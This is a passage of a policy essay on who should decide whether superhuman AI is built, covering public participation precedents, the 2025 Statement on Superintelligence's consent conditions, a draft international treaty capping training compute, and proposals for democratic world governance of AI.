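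A second example, a hazardous waste incinerator in East Liverpool, Ohio, is closer to AI. Officials planned to finish the risk analysis after burning some waste as a test. Some residents objected that the owners would by then have spent so much on building the plant that the government could not refuse permission, whatever the test showed. If citizens had helped plan the assessment, they would probably have asked for a decision before the money was spent. An AI company that tests a model only after spending heavily to train it creates the same pressure to approve it.

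This approach is slow and expensive, and the Council recommended a full version only for the few decisions that are both important and bitterly disputed. People trust regulators with aircraft and food without taking part in every assessment. There was also little evidence that the approach works. The National Academies admitted that many of the report's examples had never been carefully evaluated and that there was no clear definition of success. But a larger review by the same Council in 2008 found that well-run public participation usually improves both the quality and the legitimacy of environmental decisions, though it can do harm if organisers handle it badly.

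### The Statement on Superintelligence

The Future of Life Institute's statement of October 2025 would give scientists and the public a veto each. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is both "strong public buy-in" and a "broad scientific consensus" that developers will proceed "safely and controllably" (quoted in full in Hardin, 2026, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*). The one-sentence statement doesn't say who would measure either condition, or how.

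Pew's 2014 survey of scientists and the American public illustrates how such a rule might work if "broad consensus" means 80% of scientists and "strong buy-in" means 60% of the public.

| Proposition | Scientists who agree | Public who agree | Conditions met |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genetically modified food is safe to eat | 88% | 37% | Scientists only |
| Childhood vaccines should be compulsory | 86% | 68% | Both |
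| The US should build more nuclear power plants | 65% | 45% | Neither |

If the first limit were 90% instead of 80%, none of the three would pass. The choice of scientists matters as much, since AI safety researchers are far more worried than other academics. Superhuman AI, though, would currently fail even a lax standard. More than a third of the researchers in the 2023 AI Impacts survey saw at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. They were judging AI in general, so a consensus could still form around a particular design with good evidence of safety.

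Public support is no easier to measure. The share of Americans who would stop AI depends so heavily on the question asked that whoever wrote the poll could largely decide the result. A vote in parliament or a referendum would be harder to manipulate than a poll, but it would show only what one country wanted.

The prohibition would stay if scientists agreed that a system was safe but the public still refused it. People who might have lived longer because of the technology would then lose that chance, as may be happening on a smaller scale with some uses of genetic modification. The prohibition would also stay if the public was enthusiastic but scientists were not convinced. That is easier to defend, because otherwise a majority would be exposing everyone else to a danger that nobody understood.

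Scientists also can't settle the first condition alone. Zvi signed the statement, but in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* he doubts that anyone can ever prove a superintelligence safe. He thinks developers can only reduce the risk to an acceptable level. Whether a risk is acceptable depends on how people weigh the benefits against the potential loss, so "safely" involves a value judgment. It would be clearer to ask scientists whether they agree on an estimate of the risk, and to ask the public or its representatives whether that risk is low enough.

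People disagree about whether the rule amounts to a permanent ban. One of Zvi's readers asked whether any technology, from fire to the mobile phone, had ever met both conditions. In the table, compulsory vaccination comes close to meeting them, but only after decades of use, and the rule would forbid superintelligence before anyone had used it. Ball objected that researchers can't find out whether such a system is safe without building at least large parts of it. If only one approved group could do that, it would have a dangerous monopoly. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who signed the statement, denies that it is "a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", and sees it as an ordinary demand for adequate safety measures.

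The wording supports Russell's reading, but in practice the result would depend on details the statement leaves out. Without a body to declare that the conditions had been met, a prohibition could last indefinitely by default. A law could name that body, set both thresholds, allow supervised research on weaker systems and require a new vote every few years. Even then, the prohibition might last a long time. Swiss voters approved a five-year moratorium on growing genetically modified crops in 2005, and parliament has extended it repeatedly.

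### One country's vote and everyone else's risk

National arrangements cannot stop a foreign company. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues estimated that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which considers superintelligence built with current methods almost certain to be fatal, and they have drafted a treaty to prevent its creation.

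The draft would forbid anyone to train a model with more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, a limit some existing models had already exceeded. Training with between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need approval and monitoring. Inspectors could check this because frontier training takes thousands of specialised chips. Owners could keep no more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored buildings.

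The treaty would also restrict some research, because better algorithms would weaken its controls on computing. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given ability to a third each year. At that rate, a model that once took 10²⁴ operations would take about 4 × 10²¹ after five years (10²⁴ / 3⁵), too few to need approval. Secret research on algorithms is much harder to detect than a building full of chips, so the research restrictions are probably the weakest part of the plan.

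The United States and China would run the agreement through an executive council, which could add other members. Members could use sanctions, and if necessary stronger measures, against countries that refused to join. Because the agreement would bind both countries, it answers the objection about rivalry with China better than any national law could. But two governments would set the acceptable risk for eight billion people, and Chinese citizens cannot vote their government out. The authors accept that some of the treaty's powers could help authoritarian governments, but argue that the present course is worse because it could leave between one and ten people in control of a superintelligence. The halt might last for decades, until alignment research had a record of success over many years and experts agreed that its methods worked.

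Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), which its author calls work in progress, considers who should govern a joint project to build such AI rather than forbid it. If the project gained a large enough lead, it could become a world government whether or not anyone intended this. The note therefore favours a coalition of democracies over a single company or country, under temporary terms that members would have to renegotiate. Each member would have a fixed share of the votes, since one vote per country would give people in about 100 small countries at least 100 times the voting power of Americans. Countries outside the coalition would get a share of the benefits and credible promises that the project would respect their independence. They would have no vote on the risks, though, and most of the world's people live in countries that would probably be left out.

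Landemore would include those people through worldwide consultations and citizens' assemblies, with referendums where possible. No court could enforce the resulting document. She compares it to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which governments often violate but campaigners have used against them for decades. Such pressure works slowly, and the process is better suited to finding out what people want from AI than to stopping a particular training run.

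Until countries reach some agreement, how a national decision affects foreigners will depend on whether it forbids or allows superhuman AI. If Americans vote to forbid it, people elsewhere lose its possible benefits for a time, but their own governments can still try to build it or join the ban. If Americans allow it and something goes badly wrong, people elsewhere may have no way to undo the decision. A country therefore owes the rest of the world more of a say if it plans to go ahead than if it plans to wait.
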